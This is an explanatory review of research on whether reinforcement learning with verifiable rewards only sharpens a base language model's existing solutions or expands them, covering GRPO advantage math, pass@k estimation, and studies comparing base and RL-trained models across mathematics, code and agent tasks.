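# Can reinforcement learning on synthetic problems move language models beyond sharpening?

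## What sharpening means and how it is measured

A language model first learns by predicting text. Developers then often train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. RL has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about what kind of gains these are. Some think RL only *sharpens* the base model, which is the model before RL. On this view, the base model could already produce right answers occasionally, and RL makes those answers more likely without adding new ones. Others think RL can lead a model to solutions it had no real chance of producing before.

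The difference matters because if RL can only sharpen, it can't teach a model to solve problems that the base model never solves in any feasible number of attempts. However long the training lasts, progress on those problems would have to come from more pretraining or a stronger teacher. If RL can do more, the choice of training problems becomes important, since training on a well-chosen set of easier problems might help a model solve hard ones that it couldn't learn to solve by training on them directly. Synthetic problems, which a model or a program writes for the purpose, are an easy way to test this.

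The suspicion that RL only sharpens models is older than most of the experiments that test it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a now-standard RL algorithm, found that RL improved its 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under majority vote over K samples, but not the chance that at least one of the K samples was right. The paper concluded that RL had promoted correct answers the model already had and had not improved its "fundamental capabilities". A year later, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the question famous by reporting that base models overtake their RL-trained versions once both get enough attempts.

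### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each training step starts with a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition question with a known numerical answer or a coding task with unit tests. The model writes several attempts, called rollouts, each containing reasoning followed by an answer. The program gives a rollout a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make right rollouts more probable and wrong ones less so, and the next step uses fresh rollouts from the adjusted model. The model sees no worked solutions, so training reinforces only text the model wrote, and the only outside information is the problem and one bit of reward per attempt.

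How hard to push on each rollout depends on the algorithm. The most common one in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. It draws a group of $G$ rollouts on the same problem and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's $G$ rewards. Leaving some safeguards aside, the update for the problem is the sum $\sum_i \hat A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes $y$ in reply to problem $x$. A positive advantage makes a rollout likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. The safeguards are a clip on how far one step may move the probabilities and, optionally, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

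Suppose one rollout in a group of 32 is correct. The mean reward is 1/32, the correct rollout gets an advantage of about 5.6, and each of the 31 wrong ones gets about −0.18. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the general rule that, at success rate $p$, the advantage of a correct rollout scales as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. This extra weight on rare successes is useful for hard problems, provided that at least one rollout succeeds.

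If no rollout in the group is correct, every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The whole sum is then 0, and only the optional penalty still acts, pulling the model back towards the reference. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets out this derivation step by step. The sum is also 0 when every rollout is correct, because every reward then equals the mean. In both cases the numerators are 0 whatever the denominator, so GRPO's normalisation is not the cause. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing methods provably fail to learn from questions that the model always fails or always solves.

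A group of $G$ rollouts on a problem with success rate $p$ is all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. With $p = 0.001$ and $G = 32$, this is $0.999^{32}$, so about 97% of groups contain no success and the model learns something from roughly one visit in 32. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, which is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small. A problem with a tenth of the success rate therefore yields a signal about a tenth as often. At one success in 100,000, the first right answer would take some 3,000 groups on average. Less extreme problems can also be hard to learn from. On the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts.

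Trainers mostly avoid dead groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes how DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, detects these groups and samples new ones to replace them. This keeps the training batches informative, but it doesn't help the model solve the problems it failed. *EP-GRPO* also describes RL-ZVP, which uses the model's token-by-token uncertainty to build nonzero advantages even when all the rewards are the same. This gives the optimiser a training signal, but an unsolved problem still provides no correct solution to reinforce.

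### Counting attempts

To distinguish sharpening from a larger change, researchers need to know which problems the base model could already solve. Accuracy on a single attempt is a poor guide, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries usually can't be distinguished on one try from a model that never solves it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$, pass@k approaches coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated, large number of attempts.

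The usual estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw $n \ge k$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The ratio is the share of all $k$-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. Substituting the observed rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ is simpler but gives too low a value on average. With one correct answer in ten samples and $k=5$, the estimator gives 0.50, since half of the five-sample subsets include the correct answer, while the simpler formula gives 0.41.

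Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how varied the outputs are. For a 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was the best temperature for pass@1 and 0.8 the best for pass@100, because varied samples make it more likely that at least one of the 100 is right. A single temperature may therefore suit a base model better than its RL-trained successor, or the reverse.

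Guessing is a worse problem in mathematics. Answers in the AIME, an American competition used as a standard test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked these numbers at random would reach a pass@256 of about 23%. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the reasoning themselves, and they put more trust in results on code, where guesses are unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

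A model may also be able to solve a problem that it has failed many times in a row. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Invisible Leash* that after 0 successes in 8,192 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still about 0.037%. After 128 failed attempts, the same formula gives 2.3%. A problem with a true success rate of 1% goes unsolved through 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time. Any collection of problems labeled "unsolvable" because every attempt failed will therefore include some that the model would solve in a second round of sampling.

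On a single problem, higher accuracy means higher pass@k for every $k$. Over a set of problems, average accuracy can rise while average pass@k falls for some $k$. For example, suppose the base model solves two problems at rates of 0.05 and 0.01, and RL changes those rates to 0.60 and 0. Average accuracy rises from 0.03 to 0.30, but average pass@k falls at large $k$ because the model no longer solves the second problem.

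| Attempts per problem (k) | Mean pass@k, base model | Mean pass@k, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The curves cross between 27 and 28 attempts. After training, the model is ten times more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its coverage has fallen from two problems to one. The way RL samples solutions could explain this loss. At a success rate of 0.01, nearly three quarters of 32-rollout groups contain no success, so training seldom reinforces solutions to the harder problem. Meanwhile, every success on the easier problem changes parameters that both problems share. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, describe a "rich-gets-richer" effect of this kind, in which RL samples a successful rollout, raises its probability, and so samples it more often, while the outputs become less varied.

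### The argument that RL only sharpens

In its simplest form, the argument is that RLVR rewards only what the model samples, so an answer the model never samples gets no reward.

The mathematical form starts from the penalty for drifting. Many recipes maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best possible distribution under this objective in closed form. For a problem $x$ it is

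$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. They read this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A prior of zero stays zero, whatever the evidence.

With rewards of 0 and 1, training to this optimum multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so the odds among right answers stay as they were. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, work out the consequence. If the base model puts total probability $Q$ on right answers, the optimum puts on them

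$$\frac{Qa}{1-Q+Qa}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}.$$

This is zero at $Q=0$, and the gain is never more than $(a-1)Q$. They conclude that GRPO is a "conservative reweighting scheme" that cannot discover wholly new solutions.

How conservative it is depends on $\beta$, though. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor $a$ is about 22,000, which lifts a success rate of 0.001 to 0.96 and a rate of one in a million to 2%. The ideal optimum would therefore make some very rare answers routine. Real training falls short of it largely because an optimiser cannot reweight answers that were never sampled. For long solutions, Ni and colleagues argue that the probability of a given string can shrink exponentially with its length, so the amplification has to grow to match. Some recipes also drop the penalty, and then the formula no longer applies. Any distribution over right answers then maximises the reward, including one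 that always repeats a single solution, a collapse that Korbak and colleagues warn about.

The word "sharpening" also has a stricter meaning, introduced by Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They asked how a model could improve without outside feedback, given that training on its own outputs cannot create information it lacks. They start from the premise that models are often better at judging responses than at writing them. They define sharpening as any process that tilts a base model towards responses that the model itself scores more highly, for example by their log-probability $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. Computing that score for a given response is easy, but finding the highest-scoring response is NP-hard in the worst case, so training can do useful computation even though it adds no information.

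RLVR is not sharpening in this sense, because its checker supplies outside information. Both can be pictured as tilting a fixed distribution, and they share the exponential formula, except that sharpening uses the model's own score in place of the reward. This picture has an exception even in the setting of Huang and colleagues. Fine-tuning a model on its own best samples works only if the base model already gives good responses enough probability, but they prove that RL with deliberate exploration can work without this condition.

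### Where the argument stops short

"Zero stays zero" never literally applies to a language model. The model picks each token through a softmax, a function that gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, so every finite string also has a positive probability, as Wu and colleagues point out. Many decoding settings cut off the least likely tokens and make some strings impossible to sample, but the model still assigns those strings a positive probability. Wu and colleagues also prove that exact reweighting never lowers pass@k at any $k$, so the formula cannot explain the lost problem in the two-problem example or the real losses at large $k$ that people cite alongside it. These losses must come from the ways training departs from the formula. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, accepts that exact support cannot grow under standard training,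 but says the severity of this limit varies with the base model, the task and the length of training.

Shared parameters are the more interesting departure from the formula, which treats each problem separately, as though a trainer could set the distribution over answers to one problem without affecting the others. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a gradient step on one changes its behaviour on others. This side effect did harm in the two-problem example, but it can also help. Suppose a model solves a target problem once in 100,000 attempts, and practice on easier, related problems raises this to once in 100. The share of 32-rollout groups that contain a success then rises from 0.03% to more than a quarter without any reward on the target, and direct RL can take over. Synthetic problems meant to work this way are called stepping stones. Whether practice on them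 transfers to the target is an empirical question that can't be settled by theorems about reweighting.

Setlur and Kumar propose a way that RL might get beyond sharpening even without special problems. If a base model is better at verifying answers than at generating them, rollouts that propose, check and revise several times reach a right answer more often than short ones do. RL reinforces these longer chains, and further training lengthens them, until the model writes sequences that the base model would almost never have produced, even though each step was already familiar. For example, ten successive steps that the base model takes with probability 0.1 each have a joint probability of one in ten billion. The reweighting formula still classifies this as amplification, but the sequences are new in practice because no realistic sampling budget would be enough to find them in the base model.

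### Three claims under one name

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating claims that need different evidence. The strongest claim is that training produces an answer that had effectively zero probability before. Because a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, "effectively zero" must be defined by a threshold. Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible when the model's success probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Sampling can lower the upper bound on that probability but can't prove that the answer was absent, so the claim is easiest to test where researchers know what the pretraining data contained.

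A more modest claim is that coverage rises at a stated $k$. For example, the trained model might solve problems that the base model does not when each gets 256 attempts. Anyone with enough computing power can check this, and the result holds for that $k$ and those sampling settings.

A separate claim is that a problem set on which direct RL stalls can be made trainable. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* that models cannot learn through RL from tasks they cannot already solve to some extent. Showing that help overcomes this obstacle requires comparing a training run directly on the hard problems with one that includes the help. The comparison is fair only if both runs use similar amounts of computation.

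A single result can support some of these claims and not others. Suppose stepping stones raise the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to 0.3, where direct RL made no progress. The problem has become trainable, and its pass@128 has risen from about 0.1% to practically 100%. But its pass@1,000,000 has barely changed, because the base model would almost certainly have solved the problem in that many attempts. A sceptic can therefore fairly say that the base model could already solve it.

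*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses a different distinction. It separates amplifying rare but reachable behaviour from "barrier-crossing discovery", in which search, interaction or new information changes what a model can reach. The paper accepts that RL can take part in such discovery but objects to crediting RL itself. On that view, if stepping stones work, the whole system that produces them deserves the credit.

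Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL can move a model beyond sharpening depends on the state of the base model. Qu proposes measuring, before RL begins, whether the model produces complete solutions within a feasible number of samples and whether it can carry out each component skill on its own. If both hold, RL amplifies the solutions the model already produces. If the model has the skills but produces no complete solutions, the difficulty lies in combining them. If it also lacks some of the skills, it probably needs other training first. Qu tested this on synthetic composition tasks with three small models. Some checkpoints that executed every component reliably still failed to improve, because no complete solution ever appeared during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on compositions, enough for complete solutions to appear at least occasionally,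 RL produced substantial gains. However, that supervised training relied on worked examples, which are unavailable for problems that nobody has solved.

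## Comparing base and RL-trained models over many attempts

Most of the evidence that RL only sharpens comes from comparing the pass@k of base models and their RL-trained versions. Yue and colleagues did this in April 2025 across more models and tasks than earlier studies, and most later work either repeats their comparison or disputes what it means.

### The crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used purely pretrained versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) as base models. Most of the RL-trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied GRPO to GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The six benchmarks ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. They drew 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, an easier competition, and usually 128 on the other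 benchmarks. Both the base and RL-trained models were sampled at temperature 0.6 with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, and their prompts contained no worked examples. Base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical text without such examples, so if anything this choice put them at a disadvantage.

The RL-trained models led on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics and science questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points (some 24 questions) at 128 attempts. Two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points above their base models on AIME 2024, but the base models still overtook them. The results were similar for code and visual reasoning, although the base models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned or distilled.

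The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 problems and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. These samples are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, the four changes on AIME would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The pattern across many models and benchmarks is therefore stronger evidence than the result from any one of them.

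The paper's tables also contain exceptions to the pattern. In a more controlled test, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of six RL algorithms on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested the models on 821 others. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three of the six level with the base model or slightly above it. On MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, all six beat the base model at 256 attempts, by one to six problems. Differences this small could easily be noise. In these runs, the trained models' large first-attempt advantage had almost disappeared by 256 attempts, which is a weaker finding than a loss of coverage.

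Longer training produced a clearer loss. As the GRPO run went from 150 steps to 450, pass@256 on the 821 test problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, which is about 43 fewer problems solved than the base model. If 200 problems had switched between solved and unsolved at random, the net change would typically be only about 14. Over the same 300 steps, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test problems. Most of what the model learned late in training was apparently specific to the problems it trained on.

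The RL-trained model may fall behind the base model over many attempts because its outputs have become less varied. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until the entropy of its outputs, a measure of how spread out its token choices are, matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. This may be because token choices can become more varied while final answers become less so, as Wu and colleagues found. In DAPO-32B, the average token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29, while the entropy of the final answers over 32 attempts fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Raising the temperature may therefore vary the wording without bringing back abandoned approaches. Yue and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting from the base model, which could be expected to preserve variety, but pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell considerably.

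Distillation, in which a small model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well above the original model throughout the pass@k curve. Wu and colleagues later compared RL with supervised training on written solutions, using the same starting model and dataset for both. On Minerva, RL with DAPO scored 41% with one attempt and supervised training scored 36%. With 256 attempts, RL scored 55%, supervised training 67% and the base model 63%. So a 7B model can learn to solve problems beyond those it initially solves in many attempts, but the written solutions supply steps from outside the model, which RL does not.

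### Whether the base model's rare successes are real

Yue and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that the base model's rare successes are more than lucky guesses. The first uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Low perplexity means the model assigns the text a high probability. For two AIME problems, they took 16 solutions from the base model and 16 from the RL-trained one, and computed the base model's perplexity on each. The RL-trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the base model's range, so they looked like text the base model would tend to write.

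The test covers only two problems, and perplexity, which averages over tokens, can hide a rare but decisive step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token that the base model would choose once in 100,000 times raises the perplexity by only about 1%. The test therefore makes it unlikely that RL taught the model a wholly unfamiliar way of writing solutions, but it can't rule out a few new ideas.

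Yue and colleagues also read solutions by hand, looking at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally guess without any reasoning, which left 18. Of the problems each model rarely solved, they found a sound solution for 5 of the base model's 6, leaving aside one unclear case, and 4 of the RL-trained model's 6. These counts don't distinguish the two models, but they show that some of the rare correct answers came from sound reasoning.

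It isn't always obvious which solutions should count as sound. One base-model solution that the paper prints as correct calculates how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. It uses the right formula, but it gets the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905.

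In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the curves cross because the base model gets some answers right by luck. They propose CoT-pass@k, which uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning before it (the "chain of thought", or CoT) are correct. In one of their examples, the base model assumes that a rhombus is a square but still gets the correct answer, 480, so the attempt counts as a success under pass@k but not under CoT-pass@k.

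Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained counterpart, DAPO-Qwen-32B, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again overtook the RL-trained model as k grew. Under CoT-pass@k, the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 because the base model soon found correct solutions too. Minerva showed no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attributed to its physics questions and free-form answers, since the RL training had used only math problems with whole-number answers.

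There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one three times. They report results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority or all three, and they read some of the hardest cases themselves. If the judge wrongly passed 10% of flawed solutions on each check and its errors were independent, only 0.1% would pass all three. But the same model reading the same text is likely to repeat its mistakes, so more would probably pass. The judge's instructions also list missing steps as an error, which could count against a base model that has the right idea but writes it up briefly.

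Their theoretical argument explains why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. If a share $p_c$ of attempts is sound and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantage of a sound attempt in a large group is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

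which is positive. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average even though the checker never looks at it. This is compatible with sharpening, because it concerns reasoning that the model already samples. The process is also incomplete. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but many of those right answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

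Their main result supports a gain in coverage at a stated k if only well-argued solutions count. It comes from one pair of models, and the effect is clear only on two tests of 30 problems each. It also doesn't change the results on code, where lucky answers are rare and the base models still caught up with the RL-trained models.

### Problems gained and lost

An average can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes, so Wu and colleagues checked whether each model solved each problem at least once. They counted a problem as gained if only the RL-trained model solved it, and as lost if only the base model did. Each model had up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and mostly 1,024 or more in other domains, though OLMo had only 256. Many of the base models had already learned long reasoning through distillation.

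Some problems would switch even without training. Two rounds of sampling from the same model would produce equal numbers of gains and losses on average, and if $N$ problems switched, the net change would typically be about $\sqrt{N}$. The last column gives $\sqrt{N}$ for each comparison.

| RL-trained model | Gained | Lost | Net change | Typical net change from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 | −127 | 15 |
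| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | −60 | 11 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 28 | 56 | −28 | 9 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 8 | 23 | −15 | 6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 16 | 23 | −7 | 6 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 83 | 104 | −21 | 14 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (visual mathematics) | 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but only the first four net losses are clearly larger than the noise. The losses are also small for the larger models. AceReason-Nemotron-14B lost about 1% of the problems its base model had solved.

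The totals also depend on how many problems there were to gain or lose. ProRL, a long RL run that is the main counterexample to the sharpening view, lost 175 of the 2,563 problems its base model had solved (6.8%) and gained 48 of the 841 it had failed (5.7%). The second rate matters more for reaching unsolved problems, and it is far from zero, although sampling the base model again would also have solved some of the 48. Only 9 of the 48 were in mathematics.

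Small benchmarks make such changes look larger than they are. At 8,192 attempts on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model of the first ProRL release scored 93.3% and the RL-trained model scored 83.3%, a difference of three problems. On a test of this size, a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 is equivalent to one problem.

### Whether longer training wins coverage back

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides by proposing that coverage first shrinks and later grows. They study how one training step changes a model's preference for a token $v$. If the token has probability $\pi(v)$ and advantage $\hat A(v)$, its score before the softmax changes on average by

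$$\eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\hat A(v)-\sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)\hat A(u)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $\pi(v)$ in front means that a rare token hardly moves, however good it is.

They illustrate the consequence with three possible actions: a common one that earns a reward, a rare one that earns a larger reward, and a common one that earns nothing. At first the model samples almost only the two common actions, so the rewarded one becomes more likely, the unrewarded one becomes less likely, and the rare one stays rare. Later the common rewarded action is nearly certain, and its probability stops growing. The rare action then earns an above-average reward when the model samples it, so it begins to replace the common one.

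The second stage requires the rare action to receive a higher reward than the common one. With rewards of 0 and 1, two correct solutions receive the same reward, so once the model almost always produces the common one, every attempt gets the same reward and training on that problem stops. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the real rewards are binary, but argue that other weighting factors in the algorithm create differences. Their account would be more convincing if the model were choosing between a method that often works and one that nearly always does. Training could then move the model from the first to the second, but only if the model still sometimes samples the second.

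Measurements during training give the account little support so far. Yao and colleagues report results for finished models and don't trace coverage through a long run. Coverage fell steadily in Yue and colleagues' GRPO run. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run for 300 steps from a distilled 1.5B model, and pass@256 on 675 olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, the number of problems solved rose from 21 to 22 and then fell to 20, the reverse of the predicted order, although changes of one or two problems mean little. These runs may have been too short to reach a second stage. ProRL's training was much longer, but between its first and second releases gains rose from 36 to 48 and losses from 163 to 175, so the net loss stayed at 127.

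The choice of algorithm may matter more than the length of training. Yao and colleagues tried a variant of GRPO that makes below-average attempts less likely but never directly reinforces the good ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way solved 20 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model and the same model trained with ordinary GRPO each solved 14. The result is promising, but 30 problems is a small test.

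The same experiments show that pass@k can be misleading on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the base model reached 100% at 256 attempts, while the GRPO-trained model reached 90.6%. Random guessing would also reach nearly 100%. The GRPO-trained model's lower score may only mean that it kept choosing the same wrong option.

### Token limits and answer formats

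A model that runs out of tokens before it answers gets no credit, so a gain in accuracy may only mean that it learned to finish in time. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models, from 1.5B to 32B parameters, with the models they started from. All of the starting models already wrote long reasoning, and each model made eight attempts per problem. If $f$ is the share of attempts that finish and $a$ is the accuracy of those that do, the change in overall accuracy splits exactly into

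$$\Delta(fa) = \Delta f \cdot a_{\text{RL}} + f_{\text{base}}\cdot\Delta a.$$

The first term is the gain from finishing and the second is the gain from reliability. Yang then separates out a third part, reach. This is the RL-trained model's score on problems that its base model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the base model's score on problems that the RL-trained model finished and got wrong all eight times.

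At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Yang also selected problems on which the RL-trained models had finished more often and scored higher under the 4,000-token limit. On these problems, the base models scored 0.44 and the RL-trained models 0.68, but the base models rose to 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. A comparison under a short limit can therefore make finishing in fewer tokens look like better reasoning. It can also hide progress, because some RL-trained models write more than their base models and do worse until the limit is raised.

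Sixteen of the 20 models had trained under limits that their base models seldom reached. All 16 became more reliable on physics problems, which made up little of their RL data. Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of four physics and mathematics sets. To check whether these gains were real, Yang followed up 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved. The base models got 56 further attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. Most of the remaining gains disappeared when Yang generated new solutions, or reflected only a difference in the form of the answer. Five of the 144 held up as real new solutions.

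The follow-up was necessary because a model that fails all eight attempts could still have a success rate of about 31%, the 95% upper limit. The study is therefore better evidence of how apparent discoveries disappear with further sampling than of coverage at hundreds of attempts. Its definition of reach is also strict, since it excludes any problem on which the base model ran out of tokens even once. Including those problems would raise reach for the second ProRL release to 6.7 points at the 8,000-token limit used in its training.

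Answer format can inflate gains in a similar way. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how GRPO changed the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment, which people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on the starting model and all the RL checkpoints together so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. RL mostly strengthened features for arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the delimiters around mathematical expressions.

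Du and colleagues then strengthened those features artificially in the starting model, without any RL. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% after RL. These scores count an answer only if it appears in the required wrapper. Under a lenient score that ignores the wrapper, accuracy changed only modestly. But a much longer RL run of 2,000 further steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, so RL eventually improved more than the format.

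Du and colleagues also took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved all 29. This is a clear demonstration of sharpening, but the problems weren't very hard for the original model. Du and colleagues had chosen them because it failed each one once when always taking its most likely next token. With ordinary sampling, it solved them in 23.5% of attempts, so the result can't be extended to problems that a model fails hundreds of times in a row.

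### Agents, and the choice of k

Mathematics and code are common in pretraining data, which might explain why base models do so well on them. Agent tasks, in which a model calls tools and reacts to the results over several turns, are probably less common there. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their released post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks, with 128 attempts per task. The base models ran in a simple harness, consisting of a system prompt and a lenient parser for tool calls. Most of them caught up with or overtook their post-trained versions. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the base version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters completed more than 85% of tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model always completed from 0% to 26%,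 but it also raised the share it never completed from 12.4% to 44%.

Their "sharpening tax" measures how much less a model benefits from retries after post-training. It starts from the area between a model's final pass@K and its curve at smaller k,

$$A(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(\text{pass@}K-\text{pass@}k\right),$$

which equals the average number of failures that come before a first success within K attempts. Oh and colleagues divide this by $K-1$ and by the failure rate on the first attempt, and subtract the post-trained model's figure from the base model's. The tax was positive in 36 of 42 cases at 128 attempts. A positive tax doesn't always mean lost coverage, however, because retries also become less valuable when a model succeeds sooner. The pass@128 figures are easier to interpret.

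Comparing these model pairs also can't isolate the effect of RL. Their developers haven't fully disclosed the training, which may include supervised stages, and Oh and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main comparison. Oh and colleagues' own RL runs isolate it better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two small puzzle environments, with five runs per method. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the RL algorithm PPO raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they raised the sampling temperature on tasks the model kept failing and lowered it on easy ones, pass@1 reached 61.1% and pass@128 was 69.7%. Adjusting the temperature therefore avoided much of the loss in pass@128 without reducing pass@1, although pass@128 remained below the starting model's.

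The number of attempts at which the curves cross varies widely. On WebShop, it was above 128 for the smallest Gemma 4 model and about 3 for the largest. A base model that does better at 1,024 attempts is useful to someone who can run them all and reliably check which one is right. For further RL, the relevant k is closer to the size of a rollout group, often 8 to 64, because a success has to occur within the group. At 32 attempts on AIME 2024, Yao and colleagues measured 49.7% for their base model and 57.3% after GRPO. An RL-trained model can therefore be better placed to learn from the next problem even when its coverage at very large k is lower than the base model's.

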